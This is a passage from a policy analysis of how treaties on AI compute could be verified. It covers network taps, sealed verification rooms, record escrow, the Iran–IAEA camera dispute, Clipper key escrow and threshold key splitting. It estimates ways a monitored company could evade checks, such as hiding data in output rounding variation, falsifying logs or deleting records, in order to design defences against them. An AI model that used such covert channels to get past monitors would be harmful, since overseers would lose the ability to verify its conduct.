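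Short retention conflicts with the MIRI design. Cankaya wants verifiers to be able to recheck old records with better software, so that a cheat has to fool future tests as well as present ones. They can't do that if the company deletes the records after a week. Keeping a random sample for several years would be a reasonable compromise if the sample were large enough for later checks. The verifier should also choose the sample after the company has done the work. Baker and colleagues warn that a company could change its behaviour if it knew, while still answering requests, which ones the verifier had chosen.

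Letting customers keep their own logs protects them from the AI company, but the verifier then has to get logs from more parties. If a foreign ministry lost its log, the AI company could fail a check through no fault of its own.

Storage itself should be cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that it would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running a model. Their calculation takes a two-terabyte drive that costs $90 and lasts a year, so storing one terabyte for a month costs $3.75. Processing a terabyte of text with a model of 70 billion weights costs about $20,000:

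3.75 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.02%

This is slightly above the headline figure but of the same order. But the calculation assumes two bytes per token, and Cankaya and colleagues point out that chatbots commonly send each token inside about 200 bytes of formatting. Storing that traffic as the tap copied it would take 100 times the space and raise the cost to about 2%. Compression should remove most of the formatting because it is so repetitive, and Cankaya and colleagues also expect storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's costs. Storage costs therefore seem unlikely to decide whether governments accept the design.

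### Who guards the examining computers

In the trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose, the verifier supplies, secures and runs the computers because it needs to trust the results. The monitored party controls what leaves the cluster. Its guards watch the outer room, limit the cables, block radio signals and check that departing staff carry no storage devices. It also supervises the verifier's operators while they work. Baker and colleagues note that companies already accept the risk of someone bribing a guard in their own data centres. The risk would be greater in a trusted cluster because a rival's staff would be working in the next room.

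The cluster could stand on the monitored party's site or elsewhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford University AI Governance Initiative) proposes a separate building, a "neutral mutually verified data center" that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and secure together. The monitored party would send its data there, and the computers would check the data against the commitments it had made earlier. The verifier would contribute tests that it kept secret from the monitored party. Both would see the results but not each other's material, and the centre would then delete the data in a way that both could confirm.

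Harack and colleagues allow for several centres in different countries, which could check the same case independently if the parties disputed a finding. The approach works only for rules that software can test, although that software could be an advanced AI system. It may also be unable to cover AI agents that use the internet, because an agent could move data into or out of the monitored system.

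Cankaya would rather put a sealed room in every monitored data centre, so that the files never leave the site. Each room might need only three racks of computers, but every extra room is another place where secrets could leak. The rooms would also need stricter protection than the data centres around them, because computers that the verifier controls would handle the company's weights and its customers' messages there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. A few bits smuggled out of the main halls would seldom help a company hide a forbidden model.

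A shared centre would be easier to guard heavily, but it would hold the secrets of several companies at once, if only briefly. The United States and China would probably prefer rooms in their own territory, since neither is likely to send a leading model's weights abroad. Countries with one or two large data centres might find a shared centre cheaper.

Separating AI from other work would make either arrangement less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from ordinary data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to their task.

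### Destroyed records and false logs

A company that keeps its own records can destroy them. The hashes show that a record existed, and the MIRI design treats a missing record as a failed challenge. This works well against selective deletion. If the company deletes the 0.1% of records that show a violation, 3,000 random challenges have a 95% chance of including at least one missing record.

But disks also fail by themselves, and an honest company that lost 0.1% of its records this way would fail 95% of such audits. If it kept two copies on separate equipment, each with the same rate of loss, one record in a million would be missing from both, and about 0.3% of audits would find a gap. A treaty could reasonably require two copies and treat further losses as suspicious.

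The threat of failing a challenge is less effective against a company that deletes all its records. The verifier would know that the company had broken its duty to keep records, but not whether it had trained a forbidden model. A government might accept the penalty for missing records if their deletion hid forbidden training. Only a copy held by someone else would preserve the evidence.

Taps reduce the problem of false logs. Staff or AI agents who rewrite the operator's log cannot change the hashes of data that has already crossed the cable. If the manifest lists an approved model for the merger question but another model answered it, repeating the job with the listed model should give a different answer.

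A company could also hide forbidden data inside permitted answers. Rounding errors make a model's output vary slightly from one run to the next, so a check that tolerates the variation leaves some room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues put that room at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

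At that rate, a company could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst-case estimate assumes that every chip is serving customers at full speed and that the company controls every answer. The rate is still far higher than the roughly 1,000 bits a day that the company could send by faking hardware failures.

Cankaya argues that the examining computers can reproduce an answer bit for bit if the company records the type of chip, the software, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. That would leave no variation in which to hide a message. It would not catch a company that did forbidden work and kept the results inside the building, so the verifier would also need other evidence, such as power readings that did not match the declared jobs or a test of whether the chips' memory held undeclared data. The design does not try to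 find secret data centres, which would have no taps.

### Disputed results and suspect equipment

A record can fail a check because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If the sealed room wrongly failed one honest record in 1,000, an audit of 3,000 would produce about three false alarms. Ignoring such failures would let cheats pass off violations as errors, while treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants tests beforehand to learn which errors are common, and an agreed procedure for deciding whether each failure came from a fault or from malice, but the draft does not supply that procedure.

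Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could respond to ambiguous findings. It could first ask for an explanation, and they recommend a standing commission of experts for this, like those in past arms control treaties. It could then sample the suspicious site more heavily, let the tests release more information, and eventually send people to read the company's code. In an emergency, it could demand that the company switch off its chips during the investigation. Other governments could also impose partial penalties, so that a state could not build up a large violation from many small, ambiguous ones.

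A hostile verifier would have a reason to start a dispute, because confidentiality would weaken as the dispute grew. If the verifier made its computers in the sealed room give a wrong answer, the answers from the three sets of computers would not match and no result would leave the room. That failure could reveal one bit of information, such as "yes, the file contains what we were looking for". Cankaya proposes agreeing in advance on how many faults to tolerate before investigating the equipment. The same limit should apply before anyone uses a fault as grounds for reading the company's code.

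The parties may also disagree about who should build the equipment. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the layout intact and is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore gives up on finding a chip that both sides trust. The two sides need to jointly trust only simple optical parts, such as the glass splitters, which either side can examine in a laboratory. For everything else, each side uses its own computers, and the two sides compare results.

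Even the fast AI chips that rerun the jobs can come from an untrusted supplier, because a simple controller gives them the inputs but withholds the answer the company declared. A sabotaged chip then cannot just copy that answer and has to do the calculation.

Because all three sets of computers must agree, the company's own set could also block the other two sets' finding by falsely reporting no violation. The verifier would learn that the sets had disagreed, which would trigger an investigation, but not what the other two had found. The third set would help only if both sides believed it was independent. If a neutral country supplied a set that used Nvidia chips, Beijing might consider two of the three sets American.

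### Tests so far

Engineers have tested some of the parts separately. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their tap in software at about 39 million bits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, roughly 2,600 times as much. They say the design still needs testing on real equipment, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Other researchers have built a device that removes hidden messages from packet labels at 100 billion bits per second, but it uses a programmable switch, which Cankaya considers too easy to tamper with for a treaty.

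Cankaya has also shown that software can reproduce the rounding errors of a small language model with four billion weights. The program was a proof of concept and was not built for speed. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared types of network tap and run a first experiment in wiping memory so that a verifier can confirm that nothing remains. None of this work shows whether the combined system would withstand a government trying to defeat it.

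The closest working precedents come from nuclear arms control. A system called CIVET measured the radiation from a warhead and showed inspectors only whether it had passed. It ran jointly developed software on simple hardware. According to Cankaya, three decades of work on electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust have produced only very minimal chips. A sealed room for AI would have to run some of the most complicated software in existence.

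Estimates of the time needed vary. Cankaya wants equipment that governments could deploy within weeks or months of a decision. Harack and colleagues think the taps might take as little as several months of focused work, but that checking compliance with the rules on data centres at scale would take a few years. They list a plan for building the neutral centre among the research still to do. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments needing an agreement sooner would have to rely largely on low-tech methods.

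## Escrow of records and their release on agreed conditions

An audit can reveal that a company has deleted its logs but cannot recover them. Escrow keeps a copy where the company cannot destroy it. In commerce, escrow means leaving something with a third party who may hand it over only in agreed circumstances. Buyers of business software, for example, often ask the supplier to deposit its source code so that they can maintain the program if the supplier goes bankrupt. In an AI agreement, the deposit would be a record of chips or computing jobs, and the third party would release it if a violation were suspected.

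The extra copy also gives spies another target, a risk that Cankaya's design avoids by keeping even encrypted data on site. A thief who copies an encrypted log can wait years until they can steal the key or someone finds a flaw in the cipher. Governments that choose escrow accept this risk so that the evidence survives if the original is deleted.

### Escrow of the data and escrow of the key

A custodian can hold the record, the key that decrypts it, or both. Suppose a power meter encrypts its readings with a public key and a custodian abroad holds the private key. The company stores the encrypted files but cannot read them, so it cannot tailor its explanations to what they show. However, it can still delete the files, and the custodian cannot recover them with the key alone.

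If a custodian holds encrypted logs and the company keeps the only key, the logs are preserved, but the company can refuse to unlock them or claim to have lost the key. A custodian with both the logs and the key could open them without the company's cooperation, but could also read them at any time. If one custodian held the logs and another held the key, they would have to act together to read them.

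| What the custodian holds | If the company deletes its copy | If the company refuses to help | Can the custodian read the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a hash | The evidence is gone | The record stays closed | No |
| Only the key | The evidence is gone | The record stays closed | Only if it obtains the file |
| Only the encrypted record | A copy survives | The record stays closed | No |
| Record and key | A copy survives | The custodian can open it | Yes |
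| Record with one custodian, key with another | A copy survives | The two can open it together | Only if they collude |

### What an escrow agreement must settle

The parties first have to agree on what to deposit. Workload logs without their attached files take up little space, and they show when a job ran and on how many chips. Checkpoints and training code are worth far more to a thief, so an agreement could let the company keep them on site and deposit only their hashes. If the company then deleted a checkpoint, nobody could repeat that stretch of training, but the log would still show that it took place. This record may be enough to enforce a limit on training compute, but not a ban on dangerous abilities.

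A custodian who cannot read a deposit cannot tell a log from random digits. Software escrow firms can check a deposit by building the program from the code. An AI custodian could require one numbered package a day, even when the site was idle, so that a missing day would be obvious. It could also have a trusted cluster open a few packages chosen at random. If a company filled one package in ten with junk, opening 30 would expose it with a probability of:

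1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

The conditions for release, or triggers, can be mechanical or a matter of judgement. A mechanical trigger might be a missing package or a power reading 10% above what the declared work would need. Governments would find it hard to block, but anyone able to fake the reading could force a release. Other triggers, such as a tip about a forbidden job, need someone to judge whether they are credible. If release requires the monitored party's consent, a guilty party will refuse, and if a rival can decide alone, it may request records out of curiosity. A panel with members from several countries could decide instead. It would need deadlines, because a government could otherwise keep a record closed by delaying each step for months.

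How much a release reveals depends on how much data each key unlocks, as well as on the treaty's wording. If one key covers a whole year, whoever receives it can open all of that year's records. A separate key for each site and day would let the panel open one site's records for a single day and leave the rest closed.

The custodian has to keep records for longer than violations usually take to come to light, which may be months after training. Destruction is harder to verify than retention, because nobody can prove that they have erased every copy of a digital file. Destroying the encryption key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, and if each day's records have their own key, the custodian can do this one day at a time. The custodian would still have to show that it had kept no copy of the key, which is easier if the key has never left a tamper-resistant device that both sides have examined.

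### Iran's retained camera recordings

Iran and the IAEA tried something close to escrow in 2021, with Iran, the monitored party, holding the records. Under a 2015 deal, Iran had limited its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions. It had also let the IAEA monitor activities outside ordinary safeguards, such as the production of parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran's parliament later passed a law to end the extra monitoring, and the government announced that the monitoring would stop on 23 February 2021.

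Two days before that date, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, agreed that monitoring could continue for up to three months, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The equipment would keep recording, but the Agency could not see the results straight away. Murphy's *IAEA says talks with Iran continue as monitoring deal set to expire* (2021) called this a "black-box-type system". The Arms Control Association noted that the details were in an unpublished annex. Salehi said on state television that if sanctions were still in place after three months, Iran would delete the recordings and remove the cameras, according to IRNA's *Iran to Disable IAEA Cameras If Sanctions Not Lifted in 3 Months* (2021).

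Release of the footage depended on sanctions relief, which was largely up to Washington. If the IAEA suspected that Iran was making undeclared parts in a workshop, it could not ask for the workshop's footage on that basis.

When the three months ended in May, Iranian officials contradicted one another. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran-IAEA cooperation unclear as 'technical understanding' expires*, the speaker of parliament said Iran would never hand over the recordings, while its envoy in Vienna announced an extension of up to a month. The IAEA believed it had an agreement until 24 June, but Iran wrote in a letter of 28 May that it had decided not to extend the understanding and would only refrain from erasing the data for up to a month. The IAEA reported in September that after 24 June it had only informal indications that the equipment was still running and that Iran was still storing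 the data.

Some of the footage was already missing by then. On 23 June 2021, an apparent attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj where the IAEA had four cameras. Iran removed the cameras and showed them to inspectors in September. One had been destroyed, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without viewing the contents, but the destroyed camera's storage unit was not among the remains. An Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the unit too, according to Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site*. Grossi doubted that the footage was really missing, Business Recorder reported. If a second copy had been kept elsewhere, the IAEA could have recovered most of the footage whether or not the attack destroyed the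 unit.

The IAEA also needed access to service its cameras, even though it could not watch the footage, because equipment that does not regularly transmit to Vienna can go only three months without servicing. On 12 September the two sides agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under the seals of both the IAEA and the Iranian organisation. Two weeks later Iran turned inspectors away from the Karaj workshop, which the IAEA considered a breach of the agreement. Iran let the Agency install new cameras there in December, but by then nobody could be certain the workshop had stayed idle.

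A seal can show that someone has opened a container, but it cannot stop them. In April 2022 an Iranian spokesman said Iran might still delete the footage if the talks on reviving the deal failed, according to Iran International's *Iran Says It May Delete Camera Footage Of Nuclear Sites*.

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's Board passed a resolution against Iran, after Grossi reported that Iran could not credibly explain traces of undeclared uranium at three places. The same day, Iran told the Agency that it would remove the extra equipment. Over the next three days inspectors took down 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems and left them, with their recordings, under IAEA seal at the same sites. About 40 cameras that ordinary safeguards required remained in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

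The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that the recordings might remain useful only if the cameras were back in place within three to four weeks. The Agency wanted to preserve "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of what Iran had made and where it was. Suppose the recordings showed that Iran had made 2,000 centrifuge rotors. Inspectors who returned within days could expect to count about 2,000. If they returned a year later and counted 2,500, they could not tell whether Iran had made 500 more, or had made 1,500 more and hidden 1,000.

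Five months after the removal, the IAEA said it would have to check that the recordings were intact, complete and accurate, and compare them with Iran's declarations. Even these checks would not explain the months without cameras. The Agency installed cameras at workshops in Isfahan in May 2023 (IAEA, 2023), but they could not fill that gap. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) stated that the Agency had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges and their parts and would not be able to restore it.

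The same report noted that Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 destroyed two buildings at Karaj and hit a building at the Tehran Research Center and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. The Agency once had cameras at all three sites, so the attacks may have destroyed sealed recordings if Iran had not moved them. In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to any nuclear site in Iran except the Bushehr power plant, which they had visited in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

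The arrangement had some value because it kept most of the cameras recording for 15 months, when the likely alternative was to switch them off. Iran does not appear to have carried out its threat to delete the footage, and in November 2022 the IAEA still described the data as being under its seal in Iran. But as custodian, Iran could use the recordings as leverage, and anything that damaged its workshops could also damage the evidence. A copy in a third country would have removed both problems. It would not have prevented the gap after June 2022, because that footage was never recorded.

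Iran might well have refused to send a copy abroad. After the Karaj attack, Grossi had to deny that the IAEA's cameras had helped the attackers, and he offered to let Iran examine the cameras, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*.

An AI agreement could tolerate even shorter gaps. The 10,000-chip site in the earlier example could complete a training run just over the MIRI draft's limit in about three days:

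700,000 chip-hours ÷ (10,000 chips × 24 hours) ≈ 2.9 days

A three-week interruption, which the IAEA thought it might survive in Iran, would leave time for seven such runs.

### The Clipper chip

In Iran the party under inspection held the deposit, but under the US Clipper chip plan, the government that wanted to listen to the calls would have held the keys. The Clinton administration announced the chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls, in April 1993. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had designed the chip's cipher and kept it secret.

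Each chip had its own permanent key. The government would split a copy into two parts, each useless alone. NIST, a standards agency within the Commerce Department, would hold one part, and an office in the Treasury Department would hold the other. The phones used a new key for every call. The chip encrypted this call key with its permanent key, then sent the encrypted key and its own serial number down the line in a short block of data. Police tapping the line could read the serial number and present their legal authority to the two agencies. With both parts, the police could recover the chip's permanent key, use it to decrypt the call key, and then decrypt the conversation.

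Cryptographers objected that nobody outside the government could properly test a secret cipher. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the escrow mechanism. The receiving chip accepted a block if its 16-bit checksum was correct, and the checksum had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try false blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on the device Blaze tested. The call would still be encrypted, but the police could not use the block to get its key.

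In 1997, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of public-key cryptography, published a broader critique, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They argued that any such system creates a second route to the readable message, which corrupt employees and hackers can use as well as the police. A store of many people's keys is also an unusually attractive target. The system would have to serve huge numbers of users and answer police requests within hours, and they doubted that anyone knew how to build something so complex securely at a reasonable cost.

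By then Clipper had failed commercially. AT&T made a telephone device with the chip, but the US government was its main customer. Foreign buyers had little reason to want a phone whose keys were held by the US government, and people could download strong encryption software without escrow for free. From 1994 the administration moved towards schemes in which private companies could hold the keys, but these met similar objections. The administration had also used export controls on encryption to encourage companies to adopt escrow, and in 2000 it relaxed most of those controls.

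Some of the critique is less serious for AI records. An agreement might cover a few hundred data centres instead of millions of telephones, and a panel could take days over each request. A data centre's owner would also know about the release, whereas a wiretap has to stay secret from its target. However, concentrating secrets in one place is more dangerous for AI records, because a single deposit might describe how a company trained its best model.

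Clipper's two key holders were separate offices but not independent, because both belonged to departments whose heads the president could dismiss, and both would have obeyed the same laws and secret court orders. The split protected people against one dishonest clerk, but not against a government that misused the system. If an AI treaty split a key between the US Commerce and Energy Departments, China would reasonably count them as one holder, and the US would take the same view of two Chinese ministries. Two private firms in one country would be little better if a single court could compel both. A useful test is whether any one government could make both holders open a record, or make both refuse.

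### An unexplained power reading

Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip site declares that on 14 March it used 7,000 chips and switched off the other 3,000 for repairs. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site should have drawn 9.8 megawatts. For 18 hours that day, the meter showed 13.3 megawatts. The excess would have powered 2,500 chips:

3,500 kilowatts × 18 hours ÷ 1.4 kilowatts = 45,000 chip-hours

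At 40% of capacity, these chips could have carried out 6.5 × 10^22 operations. That is about 6% of the MIRI draft's limit on training, but above the 10^22 operations at which a government would have to report a planned run.

The operator has a week to explain. It blames a test of the cooling system but cannot produce a maintenance record. The panel therefore authorises releasing only the log for 14 March. One custodian sends that day's encrypted package to a trusted cluster, and the other supplies the key there. Software checks the package against its deposited hash, then looks for jobs on the 3,000 chips that were supposedly off.

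The log might show that engineers had finished the repairs early and used the chips to answer customers' questions. The cluster would then report a false declaration but no forbidden training. If the log instead showed a training job started from a checkpoint saved on 13 March, the panel would have good reason to open that day's log too. It could work backwards this way until it had the logs for the whole run.

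The log might also show no job on those chips, which would mean that either the meter was wrong or the operator had left the job out. Inspectors could not tell which from the escrowed records, because escrow preserves only what the operator deposited. They would have to test the meter and examine the chips.

Once the matter was closed, the cluster would wipe the readable log and the second custodian would destroy the key for 14 March. A rival that could tamper with the meter might still fake anomalies on the days it most wanted to see. A limit of ten releases a year would keep 97% of days sealed. A cheating operator could use up that limit by causing harmless anomalies in January, so the limit should not apply to days that the panel links to a confirmed violation.

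### Deposits after withdrawal or collapse

A government that leaves an agreement will want its companies' records back, while the remaining members will want to keep evidence of any cheating. Under general treaty law, a state that withdraws is still responsible for violations it committed as a member, but that principle has little practical value if the state takes the evidence with it.

If the custodian returned the records to any government that withdrew, a government that had cheated could withdraw just before a release and destroy the proof. Returning them would not fully protect an honest government either, since the custodian might have kept a copy. Destroying the keys would protect an honest government better, especially if its own experts could watch, but the evidence would still be lost.

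Continued sealing preserves the evidence, but someone has to pay for its storage, guard it and retain the authority to unseal it. If the panel dissolves with the treaty, there may be nobody left who is entitled to release the records. The United Nations faced a similar problem in 2007, when the Security Council closed UNMOVIC, its weapons inspectorate for Iraq. The Council asked the Secretary-General to keep the sensitive information in UNMOVIC's archives under strict control. UNMOVIC had a permanent parent organisation that could take over its files, but a body created by the United States and China alone might not have one.

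A treaty could combine these approaches. It could require six months' notice of withdrawal, twice what the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, with deposits and releases continuing during that period. After that, records from days already in dispute would stay sealed until a named outside body had ruled on them. The custodian would destroy the keys to the other records after a fixed period, perhaps two years, by which time many of the training methods would be out of date. It could keep the padded hashes indefinitely to help authenticate any log that surfaced later.

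A government that wants to leave quickly may ignore the notice period. Iran's letter about the cameras reached the IAEA on 8 June 2022, and inspectors began removing them the next day. If a member left suddenly, the remaining members could open past records only if both the data and enough of the key were already outside the departing country. The United States and China would probably find that the hardest term to accept.

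## Dividing decryption keys among several parties

Dividing a decryption key among several parties can keep enough of it outside a country that leaves the agreement, but simply cutting the key into pieces works badly. If four parties each held a quarter of a 256-digit binary key, any three of them would have only 64 digits left to guess, which a well-funded intelligence service could do. If one party lost its quarter, the other three would need the same search to decrypt anything.

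### Shamir's secret sharing

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in *How to Share a Secret*. He started from a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, one to block each possible group of five, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

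Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic instead of physical locks to split a secret into n shares. Anyone with k shares can easily compute the secret, but k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer, who creates the shares, picks a random number, here 3, and writes

f(x) = 5 + 3x modulo 17

"Modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The secret is the value at x = 0, and the holders receive the values at 1, 2 and 3:

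f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11, f(3) = 14

Two points determine a straight line, so any two holders can work out its value at zero. Holders 1 and 2 see that the value rises by 3 at each step, so they subtract 3 from holder 1's value of 8 and get 5. Holders 1 and 3 see a rise of 6 over two steps and reach the same answer.

Holder 1 alone knows only that the line has the value 8 at x = 1. The secret could be 5 with a slope of 3, or 0 with a slope of 8, or 12 with a slope of 13, since 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, no matter how much computing power Holder 1 has.

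To require three holders, the dealer adds a random multiple of x², because it takes three points to determine the resulting curve. A real system would also replace 17 with a prime number of at least 78 digits to fit a 256-bit key.

A dishonest holder can still prevent decryption by submitting a false share. If holder 2 submits 12 instead of 11, the line gives a key of 4, which does not open the file, and holder 1 cannot prove who lied. In later versions of the scheme, the dealer publishes commitments that let anyone check a share without learning it. An AI agreement would need such a check, since a holder could otherwise block an inquiry while appearing to cooperate.

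### Using a key that nobody holds

In Shamir's scheme, the dealer who splits the key knows all of it. The person who later combines the shares also learns the whole key and could use it to open every other file locked with it.

Threshold decryption removes the exposure at the end. Each holder applies its share to the locked file and sends only the result. Suppose that opening a file means calculating c^5, where c is a number stored with the file and 5 is the secret key. Holder 1 calculates c^8 and holder 2 calculates c^11. Since 5 = 2 × 8 − 11, a computer can combine the two results without ever handling the key:

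(c^8)² ÷ c^11 = c^5

Nobody knows a practical way to recover the share 8 from c^8 when the numbers are as large as those in real systems. Each file has its own c, so the results for one file don't help decrypt another.

Joint key generation removes the dealer. Suppose the holders are the United States, China and a neutral body. Each invents a random line of its own and sends the other two their points on it. Each holder then adds up the three values it has:

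| Line chosen by | Value for the United States (x = 1) | Value for China (x = 2) | Value for the neutral body (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| China: 10 + 9x | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| Neutral body: 10 + 10x | 3 | 13 | 6 |
| Sum modulo 17 | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The sums are the same shares as before. The secret is the remainder when 2 + 10 + 10 = 22 is divided by 17, which is 5, but no holder has seen all three starting numbers. The holders can also calculate the matching public key together, and meters in data centres can use it to encrypt records from then on.

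Holders can renew their shares without changing the key. They jointly create a random line that passes through zero, such as 4x, and add its values to their shares, which become 12, 2 and 9. The secret is still 5. A spy who stole the American share (8) in January and China's renewed share (2) in July would calculate 2 × 8 − 2 = 14 instead of 5. Renewal works only if the holders erase their old shares and the spy has not already collected two from the same period.

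### Leak and deadlock

A divided key can fail because too many holders lose control of their shares or because too many refuse to use them. Under a k-of-n rule, a thief needs k shares, while n − k + 1 refusals keep a record closed. Suppose each share has a 10% chance of reaching a thief, each holder has a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate request, and all of these events are independent. These are illustrative figures, not estimates. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chance of a leak is:

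3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

| Rule | Chance of a leak | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 3-of-7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |

Requiring every key holder's consent almost eliminates leaks, but more than a quarter of legitimate requests then fail. Shamir also warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. Requiring consent from three of five holders, rather than two of three, makes both leaks and failed requests less likely, but leaves more holders to vet and protect.

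The gain depends on the holders failing independently, which allies do not. If three of the five holders are close allies who share intelligence and vote together, a spy who reaches one has effectively reached all three, which is enough to open a record. If the allies refuse to open a record, the other two holders cannot open it either. Both risks return to 10%, the same as with a single holder.

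Shared equipment has a similar effect. Holders would probably keep their shares in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices for storing keys. One expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every such module they had obtained. If there were a 2% chance that all five holders' modules had the same exploitable flaw, the risk of a leak under 3-of-5 would rise from 0.9% to 2.8%. Buying from different manufacturers would reduce this risk, though the modules might still contain some of the same parts.

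Refusals can also come together. Governments that approve routine requests separately may all refuse during a military crisis, when the request matters most.

### Two rivals and a neutral body

The 2.8% figure also treats every holder as an outsider with no interest in the contents. That is wrong when two of the three holders are the United States and China. If the record is a Chinese workload log, the United States already has one share and may want to read the log. Assuming it can get the encrypted file, it needs only one more share, from the neutral body or from China:

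1 − 0.9² = 19%

The neutral body also decides whether a legitimate inquiry goes ahead. If China has something to hide, it will refuse to open its records, and the United States will presumably agree to open them. In a dispute, a 2-of-3 rule therefore gives the neutral body almost as much power as holding the whole key would, because either rival can open the other's records with the neutral body's consent.

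Dividing the neutral body's share again would help. Five countries could hold pieces of it under a 3-of-5 rule, so the United States would have to win over three of them. But if each rival nominated two of the countries and those four followed their sponsors, the fifth would decide alone.

An agreement could instead give the record's owner a veto, either by requiring all three shares or by requiring the owner's share and one other. The table compares these rules for a Chinese log, using the same 10% chances of theft and of refusal by the neutral holders. It assumes that the United States supports the inquiry and that China is guilty and refuses.

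| Rule | Chance that the United States can open the log improperly | Chance that the inquiry is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three | 19% | 10% |
| Any two, with the neutral share held 3-of-5 | 11% | 0.9% |
| China and either other holder | 10% | 100% |
| All three | 1% | 100% |

China could presumably guard its own share better than the table assumes. If the risk of theft were 1%, the chance of improper access would be 11% in the first row and about 2% in the second. The five-country version would then protect China fairly well and still let an inquiry proceed without its consent. Whether Beijing would believe that five other governments were independent of Washington is a separate, political question.

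### The owner's veto and the cost of refusing

An owner with a veto can block an inquiry, but an agreement can attach consequences to blocking. It could presume that a refusal hides a violation. It could also, as Baker and colleagues note, define the refusal itself as a procedural violation, so members would not have to guess at the motive. Each holder would have, say, seven days to send a signed answer, and the secretariat would report any refusal or silence to all members. The same duty should apply to the rival and the neutral body, since either might also stall.

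A refusal is still weak evidence of cheating. Suppose that 5% of the governments that receive a request are cheating, that cheats refuse 90% of the time, and that honest governments refuse 10% of the time because the log covers a military project or a valuable training method. The chance that a government that refuses is cheating is then:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%

A government's refusal to release data might justify an inspection or a closer look at the site's power readings, but it would be a poor basis for sanctions. If every refusal brought severe penalties, a rival could make repeated requests to force an honest government to either expose its secrets or accept the punishment. The panel that authorises releases should therefore require some evidence before a refusal counts against anyone.

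A government will also consent more readily if its consent opens only one record. The parties can arrange this by dividing just one private key. The equipment in the data centre encrypts each record with a new key, encrypts that key with the joint public key, and stores the encrypted key with the record. To release the log for 14 March, for example, the holders apply their shares only to that log's encrypted key, which is perhaps a few hundred bytes long. They never have to handle the log itself.

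Because the holders cannot see which record a locked key belongs to, a rival could submit the locked key for a laboratory's best training run and falsely label it "14 March". To prevent this, the equipment should tie the site and date to each locked key when creating it, so that unlocking fails if the label is false. The parties could also create separate joint keys for different kinds of record. A 2-of-3 rule might be acceptable for chip registers, while a log with a checkpoint attached might need the owner's consent.

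### The ICANN root key ceremonies

The key that protects the internet's directory of names is a working example of divided control. When someone types a web address, the directory supplies the number of the right computer, and digital signatures let the user's software check that nobody has forged the answer. These signatures form a chain that leads up to one root key. ICANN, a non-profit based in California, is responsible for the root key and uses it at ceremonies held about four times a year, alternately in California and Virginia.

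The private key stays inside hardware security modules, except for encrypted copies for backup and distribution. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the key, requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to activate a module (*KSK Key Management Policy v3.8*). The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI, or Verisign, the company that maintains the root directory. In practice, each officer keeps a key to an on-site safe-deposit box containing a smartcard for the module.

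A different group of seven people holds shares for emergencies. Five of them must cooperate to recover certain master material, according to BTW Media's *dnssec key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, which attributes the figure to ICANN's practice statement. The lower quorum for routine work makes sense because signing has to happen on schedule. Under the earlier 10% assumption, too few officers would cooperate only 0.02% of the time. The chance that at least three were compromised would be 2.6%, but a thief would need more than three officers' credentials because other people control the safes and the equipment. IANA's *KSK Key Management Procedure v3.7* also provides for a ceremony administrator and for internal and external witnesses. IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs afterwards, according to its *DNSSEC Information*.

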